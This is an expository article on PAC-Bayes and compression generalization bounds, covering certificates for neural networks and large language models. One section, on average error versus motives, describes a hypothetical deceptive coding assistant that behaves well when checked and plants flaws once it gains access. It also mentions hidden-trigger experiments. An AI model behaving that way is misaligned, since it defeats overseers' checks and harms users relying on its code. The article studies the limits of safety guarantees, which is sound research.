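# PAC-Bayes and Compression Bounds as a Template for AI Safety Guarantees

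## What a generalization bound says and where the prior enters

A generalization bound is a theorem of statistical learning theory that gives an upper limit on how often a trained model will err on new data, based on how often it erred on its training data. PAC-Bayes bounds and compression bounds belong to one family of such theorems. They combine a training sample with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models chosen before seeing the data, to give this limit. *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Alquier, 2024) gives a typical result: with probability at least 0.99, the model's error rate on future cases is at most 0.12.

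PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a term Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999). Olivier Catoni developed the theory much further in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), and Alquier's tutorial covers its current form.

AI safety researchers have reason to study these theorems because a theorem might support claims about how a model behaves on inputs that nobody has tested, and it would attach a probability to those claims.

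### Risk, and what the sample can tell about it

A hypothesis is one candidate model, treated as a function from inputs to outputs. A spam filter, for example, maps e-mails to the labels "spam" and "not spam". A neural network with one setting of its weights is one hypothesis, and the same network with other weights is another. A loss function scores each output, here with a number between 0 and 1. The usual loss for classification is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

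Suppose inputs and their correct answers come from some probability distribution $D$. The risk of a hypothesis $h$, written $R(h)$, is its average loss over $D$. For classification, this is the error rate on future cases. We can't compute the risk because we don't know $D$, which might be the distribution of next year's e-mails. We instead compute the empirical risk $\hat r(h)$, the average loss on a sample of $n$ examples.

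The basic theorems assume that the $n$ examples are independent draws from $D$, and that the model will also face data from $D$ in use. Catoni states that this randomness comes from how the statistician plans the experiment, for instance by drawing cases at random from the population on which the classifier will later run. A convenience sample may not have this property, and later mathematical analysis cannot supply it.

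A random sample can be unrepresentative, so every bound comes with a confidence level $1-\delta$, where the probability is over the draw of the sample. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own sample and computed a bound at $\delta = 0.05$, we would expect at most about fifty of the bounds to be false. A certificate is a computed upper bound on risk that holds at a stated confidence level. The model's true risk may be lower. Alquier distinguishes such bounds from "oracle" bounds, which compare a model with the best one available but cannot be computed from data because they contain unknown quantities.

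### The compression bound

Take a single hypothesis $h$ that someone picked before the sample existed. Its losses on the examples are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 with mean $R(h)$, and the empirical risk is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that this average comes out much too low:

$$\Pr\big[R(h) > \hat r(h) + \varepsilon\big] \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

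Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$. With 100,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 0.39 percentage points, so a large, fresh test set gives a good estimate of a finished model's error rate.

The argument fails for a trained hypothesis, because training uses the sample to choose it. If a thousand people each guess at random how the same ten coin flips came out, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 62 percent. That person's perfect record would tell us nothing about how well they will guess the next flips. Similarly, when training picks the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk out of millions, that hypothesis may fit the sample well only by chance.

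To fix this, we make the margins wide enough that, with probability $1-\delta$, no hypothesis exceeds its own margin. The bound then holds for whichever hypothesis training chooses. We set these margins using the union bound, by which the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This lets us divide the total failure probability $\delta$ among the hypotheses. With $M$ hypotheses and equal shares, each receives $\delta/M$, and the term $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the margin becomes $\ln(M/\delta)$. Equal shares are impossible when there are infinitely many hypotheses, and wasteful when some hypotheses are much more likely than others to be useful.

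The compression bound divides the budget by description length. Fix a decoder, meaning a program that turns strings of bits into models. The description length $L(h)$ is the number of bits that this decoder needs to rebuild $h$. The code must be prefix-free: no model's code word may be the beginning of another's. The words 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. Kraft's inequality then holds:

$$\sum_h 2^{-L(h)} \le 1.$$

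We can see why by feeding the decoder random coin flips. The flips begin with the code word of $h$ with probability $2^{-L(h)}$. They cannot begin with the code words of two different models, since one code word would then be the start of the other. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1. For the four code words above, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

Now give each hypothesis the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-L(h)}$ of the failure budget. By Kraft's inequality the shares total at most $\delta$. Putting this share in place of $\delta$ in the Hoeffding margin turns $\ln(1/\delta)$ into $L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the following therefore holds for every hypothesis at once:

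$$R(h) \le \hat r(h) + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Learning theorists also call this an Occam bound, after Occam's razor. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) restates the bound from the 1998 paper with a general prior weight in place of $2^{-L(h)}$. The bound needs no assumption about the learning algorithm, so one may choose the model after seeing the data, provided its description includes everything the decoder needs to rebuild it. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) relies on this freedom.

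### Ten thousand bits

Suppose that a trained classifier compresses to $L = 10{,}000$ bits, about as much as 1,250 characters of plain text, and that the sample holds $n = 100{,}000$ examples. With $\delta = 0.05$ the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.693 + 3.0}{200{,}000}} \approx 0.186.$$

The bound adds about 18.6 percentage points to the training error, so a classifier that errs on 3 percent of the sample has an error bound of about 21.6 percent.

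The margin depends much more on the amount of data and the length of the description than on the confidence level. Four times as much data halves the margin, to 9.3 points. Shortening the description from 10,000 bits to 1,000, with the original amount of data, reduces it to 5.9 points. Lowering $\delta$ from one in twenty to one in a million widens it by less than two hundredths of a point. For safety engineering, this means that a guarantee can be nearly certain and still allow an error rate of about one in five.

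A bound is vacuous when it is true of every model, such as "error is at most 100 percent". The compression bound becomes vacuous once the description exceeds about 2.9 bits per training example, even if the model fits the sample perfectly. For a long time, neural networks far exceeded that threshold. The preprint of Alquier's tutorial, *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), gives the example of a toy network with 100 hidden units, weights of +1 or −1, and input images of 100 by 100 pixels. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks, so it takes about a million bits to specify one. With 10,000 training images, the bound on the error rate is 5.9, or 590 percent. (The preprint prints 13.58, which looks like an arithmetic slip, but either value is vacuous.) Better priors and heavy compression have since produced non-vacuous bounds for real image classifiers and large language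 models.

### The PAC-Bayes inequality

The compression bound treats each hypothesis separately. This is wasteful for neural networks, where a small change to the weights usually barely affects behaviour, so a good model has very many near-copies. The bound also requires a countable list of hypotheses, but weights are real numbers. PAC-Bayes bounds address both problems by using distributions over hypotheses.

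There are two distributions. The reference prior $P$ is the one that somebody fixes before seeing the sample. The posterior $Q$ is any distribution chosen afterwards, by whatever method. The word is borrowed from Bayesian statistics, but here $Q$ need not come from Bayes' rule. To make a prediction, one draws a hypothesis from $Q$ and uses it. The gap between the two distributions enters through the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler),

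$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\left[\ln \frac{Q(h)}{P(h)}\right],$$

which is zero when $Q$ equals $P$ and grows as $Q$ concentrates on hypotheses that $P$ thought unlikely. If $Q$ is simply $P$ restricted to half of its total weight, the divergence is $\ln 2$, or one bit. With a constant that goes back to the mathematician Andreas Maurer, the PAC-Bayes inequality reads as follows. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, for all posteriors $Q$ at once,

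$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[R(h)] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\hat r(h)] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

McAllester's original versions have slightly larger constants and the same shape.

The proof rests on a step called change of measure. Call a hypothesis flattered if its empirical risk is well below its true risk. Hoeffding's inequality implies that any fixed hypothesis is rarely flattered by much. Average this fact over the prior. Because $P$ does not depend on the sample, one may swap the order of the two averages, and the conclusion is that for most samples the strongly flattered hypotheses have little total weight under $P$. But the user cares about $Q$, which training may have steered straight towards them. An inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan connects the two distributions. For any bounded function $g$ of the hypothesis,

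$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[g(h)] \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{h\sim P}\big[e^{g(h)}\big].$$

Let $g$ be a multiple of the gap between true and empirical risk. If $Q$ puts much weight on hypotheses whose empirical risk is well below their true risk, the left side of the inequality is large. Then either $P$ already gave those hypotheses substantial weight, which happens only for unlucky samples, or $Q$ is far from $P$ and the KL term is large. The distance from prior to posterior thus limits how much training can have favored hypotheses that look better on the sample than they are. The inequality holds for every $Q$, so again the training method does not matter.

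To recover the compression bound, let $Q$ put all its weight on one model $h$. The KL divergence is then $\ln(1/P(h))$. If the prior is $P(h) = 2^{-L(h)}$, this equals $L(h)\ln 2$, the term in the compression bound. (If the weights $2^{-L(h)}$ sum to less than 1, one can scale them up, which only tightens the bound.) The two bounds then differ only by the logarithm $\ln(2\sqrt n)$, which changes the result by about a hundredth of a percentage point in the example with 10,000 bits.

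Spreading $Q$ over many hypotheses can give a tighter bound, as McAllester observed in 2003. Suppose that $2^{4{,}000}$ different hypotheses, each with a 10,000-bit description, do equally well on the sample. A posterior spread evenly over all of them has a divergence of only 6,000 bits from the prior, and the margin falls from 18.6 points to 14.4. However, the guarantee then applies to the average over draws from $Q$ rather than to one particular network.

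The square-root bound is also looser than necessary for models that fit the sample very well. Matthias Seeger and John Langford found a sharper inequality, which Maurer improved. When the training error is zero, its margin shrinks like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Under this inequality, a 10,000-bit classifier with no errors on 100,000 examples has a certified error rate of at most 6.7 percent.

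### Why any prior will do

None of these steps needed the prior to be right. Catoni defines a prior as a distribution that does not depend on the training sample, and the inequalities hold for any such distribution. McAllester described the guarantee in 2003 as "independent of any truth of the prior". In Bayesian statistics, by contrast, the prior expresses beliefs about the world, and false beliefs can lead to false conclusions stated with great confidence. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, contrasts Bayesian inference, which begins with a joint distribution over rules and situations, with PAC-Bayes theory, which assumes no relationship between the learner's prior over rules and nature's distribution over situations.

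The derivation of the compression bound shows why this works. The prior only divides the allowed failure probability $\delta$ among the models, and the shares add up to $\delta$ even if the prior is poorly chosen. A poor choice widens the margin. In the example, if the prior gives the model that training finds a weight of $2^{-50{,}000}$ instead of the $2^{-10{,}000}$ that a better-informed prior would have given it, the margin rises from 18.6 to 41.6 percentage points. The bound is then weaker but still valid, as it is even when the prior gives the model no weight at all and the bound becomes infinite.

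The prior must be fixed before anyone looks at the data used to compute the bound. Suppose someone trains an enormous network that has memorised its sample, and only then designs a decoder in which the single bit 0 stands for that network. The description length is now one bit, and the formula returns a margin of 0.43 percentage points. This margin is meaningless because the decoder, and therefore the prior, depended on the sample. The simplest legitimate way to let data inform the prior, which Alquier traces to Seeger, is to split the sample, build the prior on one part and compute the bound on the rest.

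The theorems leave the choice of prior open, and they cannot determine which prior will give a good bound. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a puzzle. An unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 takes the values 4, 8 and 11 at the points 4, 8 and 11. The function $f(x) = x$ fits, and so does a certain cubic polynomial (in arithmetic modulo 19), but the two disagree about the value at 0. Each belongs to a class of only 361 functions, so counting hypotheses gives no reason to prefer either. Nearly everyone prefers $f(x) = x$, and that preference has to come from outside the data. They also point out that any prior can be read as a code in which likely objects get short names, so "simple" can mean anything until someone chooses the language. They conclude that theory can rule out a large gap between training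 and test error, or rule out a poor fit to the training data, but apparently not both.

A PAC-Bayes bound remains valid even if its prior is wrong about the world. The quality of the prior affects only how tight the bound is. This is a desirable property for a safety argument, and it holds for claims about average loss on the distribution that supplied the sample.

### From average error to motives

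Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns off-distribution inputs, which have little or no probability under the sampled distribution. For example, a spam filter trained on English e-mails may well do badly on the first Finnish messages it receives, which would be a familiar failure of competence.

Here, a model's motive means what its behaviour serves to bring about across situations, including ones absent from training. The term does not imply consciousness or feeling. Suppose two coding assistants write equally sound code throughout training. The first writes sound code in every setting. The second does so when someone is likely to check, because passing the checks leads to wider access, and once it has that access it plants flaws that serve its own ends. The second assistant is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well in training because of a motive that would lead it to behave differently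 elsewhere. The spam filter's failure on Finnish e-mails does not make it deceptive, because its good record on English ones never depended on such a motive.

If the situations in which the two assistants behave differently have zero probability under $D$, their risks are identical, so a bound on risk cannot distinguish them. Experiments with hidden triggers illustrate this. A guarantee against deception would have to show that a given kind of training yields a deceptive model with at most a stated probability. It would therefore have to concern a property of the whole function, including its off-distribution behaviour, whereas a certificate concerns an average over $D$. Its probability would also have to range over what training produces, given random initial weights and a random order of examples. It is far from obvious that a prior which nobody needs to believe could supply such a probability.

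## Bounds for image classifiers and large language models

Until 2017, learning theory gave vacuous bounds for nearly all neural networks, even on their average error over the sampled distribution. That year, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy published *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained a network with about 470,000 weights to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They then replaced each weight with a bell curve and adjusted the curves' centres and widths to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. The prior consisted of bell curves around the random initial weights, which do not depend on the images. Networks drawn from the resulting posterior had a certified average error rate of at most 16.1 percent, and their average error rate on test images was 3.4 percent.

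ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was much harder. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Wenda Zhou and colleagues, 2018) used a compression bound to certify an error rate of at most 96.5 percent for a network compressed by deleting many of its weights and rounding the rest. Random guessing gives 99.9 percent, and the compressed network's test error was about 40 percent. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, 2022) lowered the ImageNet bound to 93.5 percent by letting training move the weights only within a random low-dimensional subspace, so that a short list of coordinates described the whole network. The bound fell to 40.9 percent when the paper built the prior on one part of the training images and computed the bound on the rest.

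### Two impossibility results

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, doubted that bounds based on uniform convergence could explain why ordinary training works. Uniform convergence means that the gap between sample error and risk is small for a whole set of networks at once. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and the networks did well on fresh points. They then made a second dataset by moving each training point to the other sphere and swapping its label. The trained network got almost every one of these points wrong, although the second dataset was as likely to be drawn at random as the first. Any bound on the gap that covers both typical samples and typical trained networks must therefore allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points, even though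 the true error rate is small.

This argument also applies to compression bounds, since they cover all hypotheses at once and Hoeffding's inequality limits gaps in both directions. If most networks trained on the spheres had short descriptions, the union bound would rule out the gap that Nagarajan and Kolter found. Those networks must therefore need at least about 2.9 bits per training example under any code fixed in advance, and at that length the bound is vacuous. The image results above avoid the problem by certifying either a random network near the trained one or a compressed version of it. This is legitimate, but the certificate does not directly apply to the original network.

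In *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, Roi Livni and Shay Moran (2020) showed that the bound can fail even on a trivial task. The learner has to find a threshold on a line, with points on one side labelled 0 and points on the other labelled 1. A few dozen examples are enough to find a good threshold. Yet Livni and Moran proved that, for any algorithm that learns the task, some distribution of points makes the PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large. Part of the difficulty is that a line has infinitely many places for a threshold, so a prior with total weight 1 must give some of them almost no weight.

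The theorem matters little in practice on a computer that stores thresholds in 32 bits. Under a uniform prior, describing a threshold then takes at most 32 bits, and with 10,000 examples the compression bound has a margin of 3.5 percentage points. But the theorem means that a vacuous PAC-Bayes bound is no evidence that a model generalizes badly.

### Documents as data points

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its usual loss is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) computed the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*.

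Hoeffding's inequality requires independent examples, but neighbouring tokens depend heavily on each other. Lotfi and colleagues therefore treated each document as one example and averaged the loss over its tokens. The risk is then the expected loss on a new document from the same source as the corpus. This leaves far fewer data points, since their corpus, OpenWebText, has more than 9 billion tokens but only about 8 million documents.

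The log loss also has no upper limit, because a model can give the actual next token a probability close to zero. To limit it, they mixed the model's predictions $p_\theta$ with a uniform distribution over the $V$ tokens of the vocabulary:

$$p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = (1-\alpha)\,p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + \frac{\alpha}{V}.$$

Here $x_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. The GPT-2 models have a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ every token gets a probability of at least one in about 500,000, and the loss never exceeds 19 bits. Smoothing can also raise the loss on a token, but by at most $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or 0.15 bits. One can choose $\alpha$ after training, as long as the model's description includes it.

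That left the size of the model. With eight million examples, a bound on an error rate becomes vacuous once the description exceeds roughly 23 million bits. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, which take about 500 million bits even at four bits each. Lotfi and colleagues devised a method called SubLoRA to get far below this. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each weight matrix fixed and learns a correction to it, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 768 by 768 entries, a correction of rank 4 has 6,144 adjustable numbers instead of 589,824. SubLoRA then restricts these numbers to a random subspace:

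$$\theta = \theta_0 + \mathrm{LoRA}(Pw).$$

Anyone can regenerate the random initial weights $\theta_0$ and the random matrix $P$ from a seed, so the description only has to include the short vector $w$ and a few settings. Lotfi and colleagues rounded the entries of $w$ to a small number of levels and stored them with arithmetic coding, which gives frequent values shorter codes.

The best bound for GPT-2 small was 12.12 bits per token, where uniform guessing scores 15.62. The bound on top-1 error, the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is wrong, was 96.4 percent. The 12.12-bit bound was only 1.6 bits above the compressed model's actual loss on held-out text, which was 10.53 bits. An ordinary GPT-2 small had a held-out loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76. Most of the gap between the certified bound and a useful model's loss therefore comes from compression making the model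 worse. Lotfi and colleagues note that the SubLoRA model often wrote ungrammatical text.

They also report that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence is thin. Between 124 million and 849 million parameters, the bound on the loss fell from 12.12 to 12.01 bits, and the bound on top-1 error rose slightly. They tuned the settings thoroughly only for the smallest model, so the larger ones may have room to improve. A clearer result is that the top-1 bound became vacuous when they trained on text with the tokens of each sequence shuffled. This suggests that the original bound depended on what the model had learned about word order.

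### Tokens as data points

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang et al., 2024) shows how to count each token as a data point. At position $i$ in the corpus, the earlier text is fixed, and the source of the corpus has some distribution over the next token. Subtracting the model's loss on the actual token from its expected loss under that distribution gives a difference that is zero on average given the earlier text, however strongly the token depends on that text. The running sum of these differences is a martingale, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. Azuma's inequality bounds this sum much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms.

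Applying the union bound as before gives the following. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of a sequence of $m$ tokens, for every hypothesis $h$ at once,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p_h(X_i\mid x_{<i})\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big] \le -\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log_2 p_h(x_i\mid x_{<i}) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The first term on the right is the model's average loss on the corpus, and $\hat\Delta$ measures the range of the smoothed loss.

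The left side averages the loss over the contexts in the corpus, with each next token drawn again from the true source. As Lotfi and colleagues state, the theorem gives no guarantee for contexts that differ from those in the corpus. The token-level bound is tighter than the document-level bound, but its claim is narrower because the document-level bound covers whole new documents.

How much narrower depends on how predictable text is. If only one token could follow each context, a fresh draw would repeat the corpus, and a model could do well by memorising it. Using LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source, Lotfi and colleagues found that many contexts leave the next token quite uncertain, especially at the start of a sentence. They also estimated the left side of the inequality for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This correlation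 is weak support because both quantities improve with size across a handful of models, as almost any measure of quality would.

In some applications, the old contexts are what matter. Biologists who design antibodies often start from a known sequence and look for useful changes at particular positions. For models trained on antibody sequences, Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds between 1.62 and 2.41 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

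Counting tokens allowed much longer descriptions, so severe compression was no longer necessary. For GPT-2 small, rounding the published weights after training gave a better bound than SubLoRA. Lotfi and colleagues then used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with weights rounded to two bits, together with Amber, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. The guarantee holds even though Meta has not disclosed what it trained these models on, because the inequality covers every model that the code can describe, wherever the model came from.

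| Model and method | Data points | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | documents | 12.12 | 96.4% |
| GPT-2 small, SubLoRA | tokens | 10.49 | 90.4% |
| GPT-2 small, rounded weights | tokens | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2 large, rounded weights | tokens | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit weights | tokens | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit weights | tokens | 6.39 | 58.3% |

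Within each family, the larger model has the worse bound. At two bits per weight, the margin on top-1 error is about 6 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 20 for the 70-billion-parameter model, a difference that outweighs the larger model's better fit. These bounds rank the models in the wrong order because code length grows with the number of weights, whether or not the extra weights hold any information.

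A bound of 7.6 bits is hard to interpret on its own, so Lotfi and colleagues compared it with the bounds for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of what followed the last few. A chain that looks at one previous token has a bound of 10.5 bits, but with four the bound rises to 22.4 because the table becomes so large. GPT-2 small's bound falls from 11.1 to 7.9 bits over the same range and reaches 7.6 with a context of 1,024 tokens. Word frequencies and common pairs alone therefore cannot explain GPT-2 small's bound.

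### Compute-optimal models and shorter codes

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models whose size and training data give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. This works out at about 20 training tokens per parameter. They replaced Azuma's inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies. Let $C$ be roughly the description length per training token, measured in nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). Their bound on the token-level risk, again averaged over the contexts in the corpus, is

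$$\hat r(h) + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{rounding loss}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ measures the variation in the loss, $\sqrt{2C}$ comes from smoothing, and the last term is the loss added by rounding the weights. With three bits per weight, $C$ is about 1/9. Finzi and colleagues put the four penalties at about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, a total of about 1.8. The training loss is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing would give a loss of about 11. With Azuma's inequality, the largest penalty would be about 2.6 nats instead of 1.2, because it would grow with $\sqrt C$ rather than $C$.

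Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for the Pythia models, an open family with up to 12 billion parameters, leaving out the largest because rounding damaged it too much. The bound improved with scale. However, at a fixed four bits per weight, the largest penalty, $C\ln V$, is the same at every size, so the improvement came from the training loss and the smaller terms. To argue that this penalty also shrinks with scale, they estimated the information in a model from its training curve. They added up the bits needed to transmit the training data while the model learns from it, and subtracted the bits needed to transmit it with the finished model. By this estimate, the information in a model grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. But nobody could rebuild a model from the difference between two code lengths, so the estimate is not a description length and cannot give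 a certificate.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimate with a valid code. The method uses two models, a teacher that learns from real text and a student that learns only from text it generates itself. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from a shared random seed. The teacher's probabilities determine which candidate the student trains on, so that the chosen batch is distributed like a sample from the teacher. The code records only that candidate's number. Someone who has the seed, the student's initial weights and the list of numbers can repeat the training run without the teacher.

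The expected code length of a step is close to $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t\|P_t)$ bits, where $Q_t$ is the teacher and $P_t$ the student. If they agree, almost any candidate is suitable and the step takes a few bits, while if the right candidate appears about once in a thousand, it takes about ten. The total therefore depends on how much the student still had to learn at each step, not on the number of weights. Generating enough candidates to transmit a real model would take far too long, but the bound requires only the code length. Qiu and colleagues compute it by sampling directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

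For compute-optimal models, the code was about one bit per parameter. The resulting bounds for models of up to about a billion parameters beat those from rounding to four bits, even under the generous assumption that rounding does no damage. The number of bits per parameter also fell as models grew, apart from the very smallest. When Qiu and colleagues held the loss fixed, larger models had shorter codes than smaller ones. This removes the perverse ranking of the LLaMA2 bounds and supports the trend that Finzi and colleagues could only estimate. But the certificate applies only to the student, so a company that wants to certify a model it has already trained would have to distil it into a student and deploy the student.

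### Small changes to a fixed model

Descriptions are much shorter if they only have to cover a change to an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this to a common way of improving reasoning, in which a model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes correct answers more likely. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and bounded the trained model's accuracy on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

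The model samples its answers at random, so the same prompt can give a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. To handle this, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to the score of every token and picked the token with the highest total. If the noise comes from a Gumbel distribution, this method picks each token with exactly its usual probability. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, so the noise can count as part of the sample. They used 64 answers per prompt, which made the uncertainty from random sampling negligible.

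To keep the description short, they trained a teacher model with ordinary LoRA, then distilled it into a student with very few trainable parameters, each rounded to one of five values. At 95 percent confidence, the certified accuracy was 6 to 11 percent below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 percent above the original model's. These bounds are among the most useful computed for a language model because they apply to accuracy on real tasks.

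The bounds for Qwen3.5-4B assume that the base model does not depend on the prompts in the sample, because the reference prior favours small changes to that model. Many of the mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, and the base model appeared in February 2026. If its developers trained it on those problems, the prior depends on the sample and the guarantee fails. The LLaMA2 bounds do not have this weakness because the description they use covers the entire model.

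The change can also be a prompt, with the model's weights left unchanged. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) concerns bounds for prompts that an algorithm has optimised on a small sample. Under a uniform prior, a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to encode, which makes the compression bound vacuous with 100 examples. If a more informative prior reduced this to 60 bits, the margin would be about 47 percentage points. That is still wide, but the bound would no longer be vacuous for a prompt that works nearly every time.

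### Certificates for an unmodified model

All the bounds so far apply to models that someone compressed, rounded or trained in a special way. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, certify an ordinary network $f$ through a simpler surrogate $h$. Whenever $f$ makes a mistake, either $h$ makes a mistake on the same input or the two give different answers. Hence

$$R(f) \le R(h) + \Pr[f(x) \ne h(x)].$$

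A compression or PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term on the right. We can estimate the second from unlabelled inputs not used in training. The network $f$ can be as complicated as we like, because its description length does not appear in either term.

Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With compressed surrogates, they certified an error rate of at most 3.45 percent for an MNIST network whose test error was 0.5 percent. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 35.1 percent for a network with a test error of 5.8 percent. The surrogate's own bound was 20.2 percent, and the allowance for its disagreement with the network added about 15 points. Using a PAC-Bayes surrogate instead reduced the total to 28.1 percent.

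Compression contributes little to the surrogates' own bounds. Bazinet and colleagues first trained the CIFAR-10 surrogate on half of the training images, then fitted a small compressed correction on the other half and computed the bound there. The bound favoured corrections so small that the network barely improved, if at all. In effect, the second half served as a test set for a network trained on the first.

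The same idea can bound the harm from replacing one model with another. For two language models that classify product reviews, Bazinet and colleagues certified that rounding the weights to four bits changes each model's error rate by at most about 2 percentage points. Neither the original models nor the rounded ones had non-vacuous bounds of their own.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Than and Phan (2025) compute bounds without a surrogate. They divide the input space into 200 regions, count the training images in each, and compute a penalty from the counts. For 30 unmodified ImageNet networks, they report bounds between 30 and 56 percent, depending on the network and the choice of regions.

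This result has a serious problem, because the penalty depends on the regions and the counts but not on the network. With the simplest choice of regions, it adds the same 36.65 percentage points to the training error of all 30 networks. A lookup table that stores the correct label of every training image and guesses at random on anything else would have zero training error and therefore a certified error of 36.65 percent, yet it would be wrong on about 99.9 percent of new photographs. Than and Phan state the theorem for any model, including one that depends on the training set. Unless some further condition excludes the lookup table, the theorem cannot be true in that form. The mistake is probably in a step where they treat the trained model as fixed and average over samples, since knowing which model training produced also gives us information about the sample.

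A compression bound correctly gives no useful guarantee for the lookup table, because storing 1.2 million labels at about ten bits each makes the description far too long. Any bound computed from the training set alone needs a term that distinguishes a model that has memorised the labels from one that has found a pattern.

Another approach measures complexity by the features a model uses internally. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features, from a dictionary of about 24,000, instead of the weights. For GPT-2 small, this gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token. Uniform guessing would give 15.62, and the measured loss is 7.37. With a smaller sample, the bound is vacuous.

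### The held-out test set

A much simpler way to certify an unmodified model is to test it on fresh labelled examples. The margin for a hypothesis picked before the sample then applies, with no union bound or prior. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this result for their setting, without the penalty for description length.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If we used the labels of those images and the network erred on 5.8 percent of them, Hoeffding's inequality would bound its error rate at 7.4 percent with 99 percent confidence. At the same confidence, the surrogates based on compression and PAC-Bayes gave much looser bounds of 35.1 and 28.1 percent. Their tightest bound, 17.4 percent, came from a surrogate trained on a random subset of the images and tested on the others, so it is also a held-out bound.

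The same holds for language models. Suppose ordinary GPT-2 small, which writes grammatical text, has a loss of 4.35 bits per token on 10,000 fresh documents. With $\alpha = 0.1$, smoothing adds at most 0.15 bits, and the margin at 95 percent confidence adds 0.23. The certified loss is then about 4.7 bits, compared with the document-level bound of 12.12 for the SubLoRA model.

The prior route is useful when labelled data are too scarce to set any aside, because every example can be used for both training and certification. The bound also holds for all models at once, so a developer can change the model and recompute the bound as often as they like. A test set loses its value when developers keep adjusting a model in response to the results, because the model then depends on the test examples. A developer can still reuse a test set on a fixed list of candidates with little loss of precision.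 For example, 10,000 test examples are enough to certify any of a million models to within 2.9 percentage points. That calculation no longer applies if each new model depends on earlier test results, and the developer then needs new test data or a more careful analysis.

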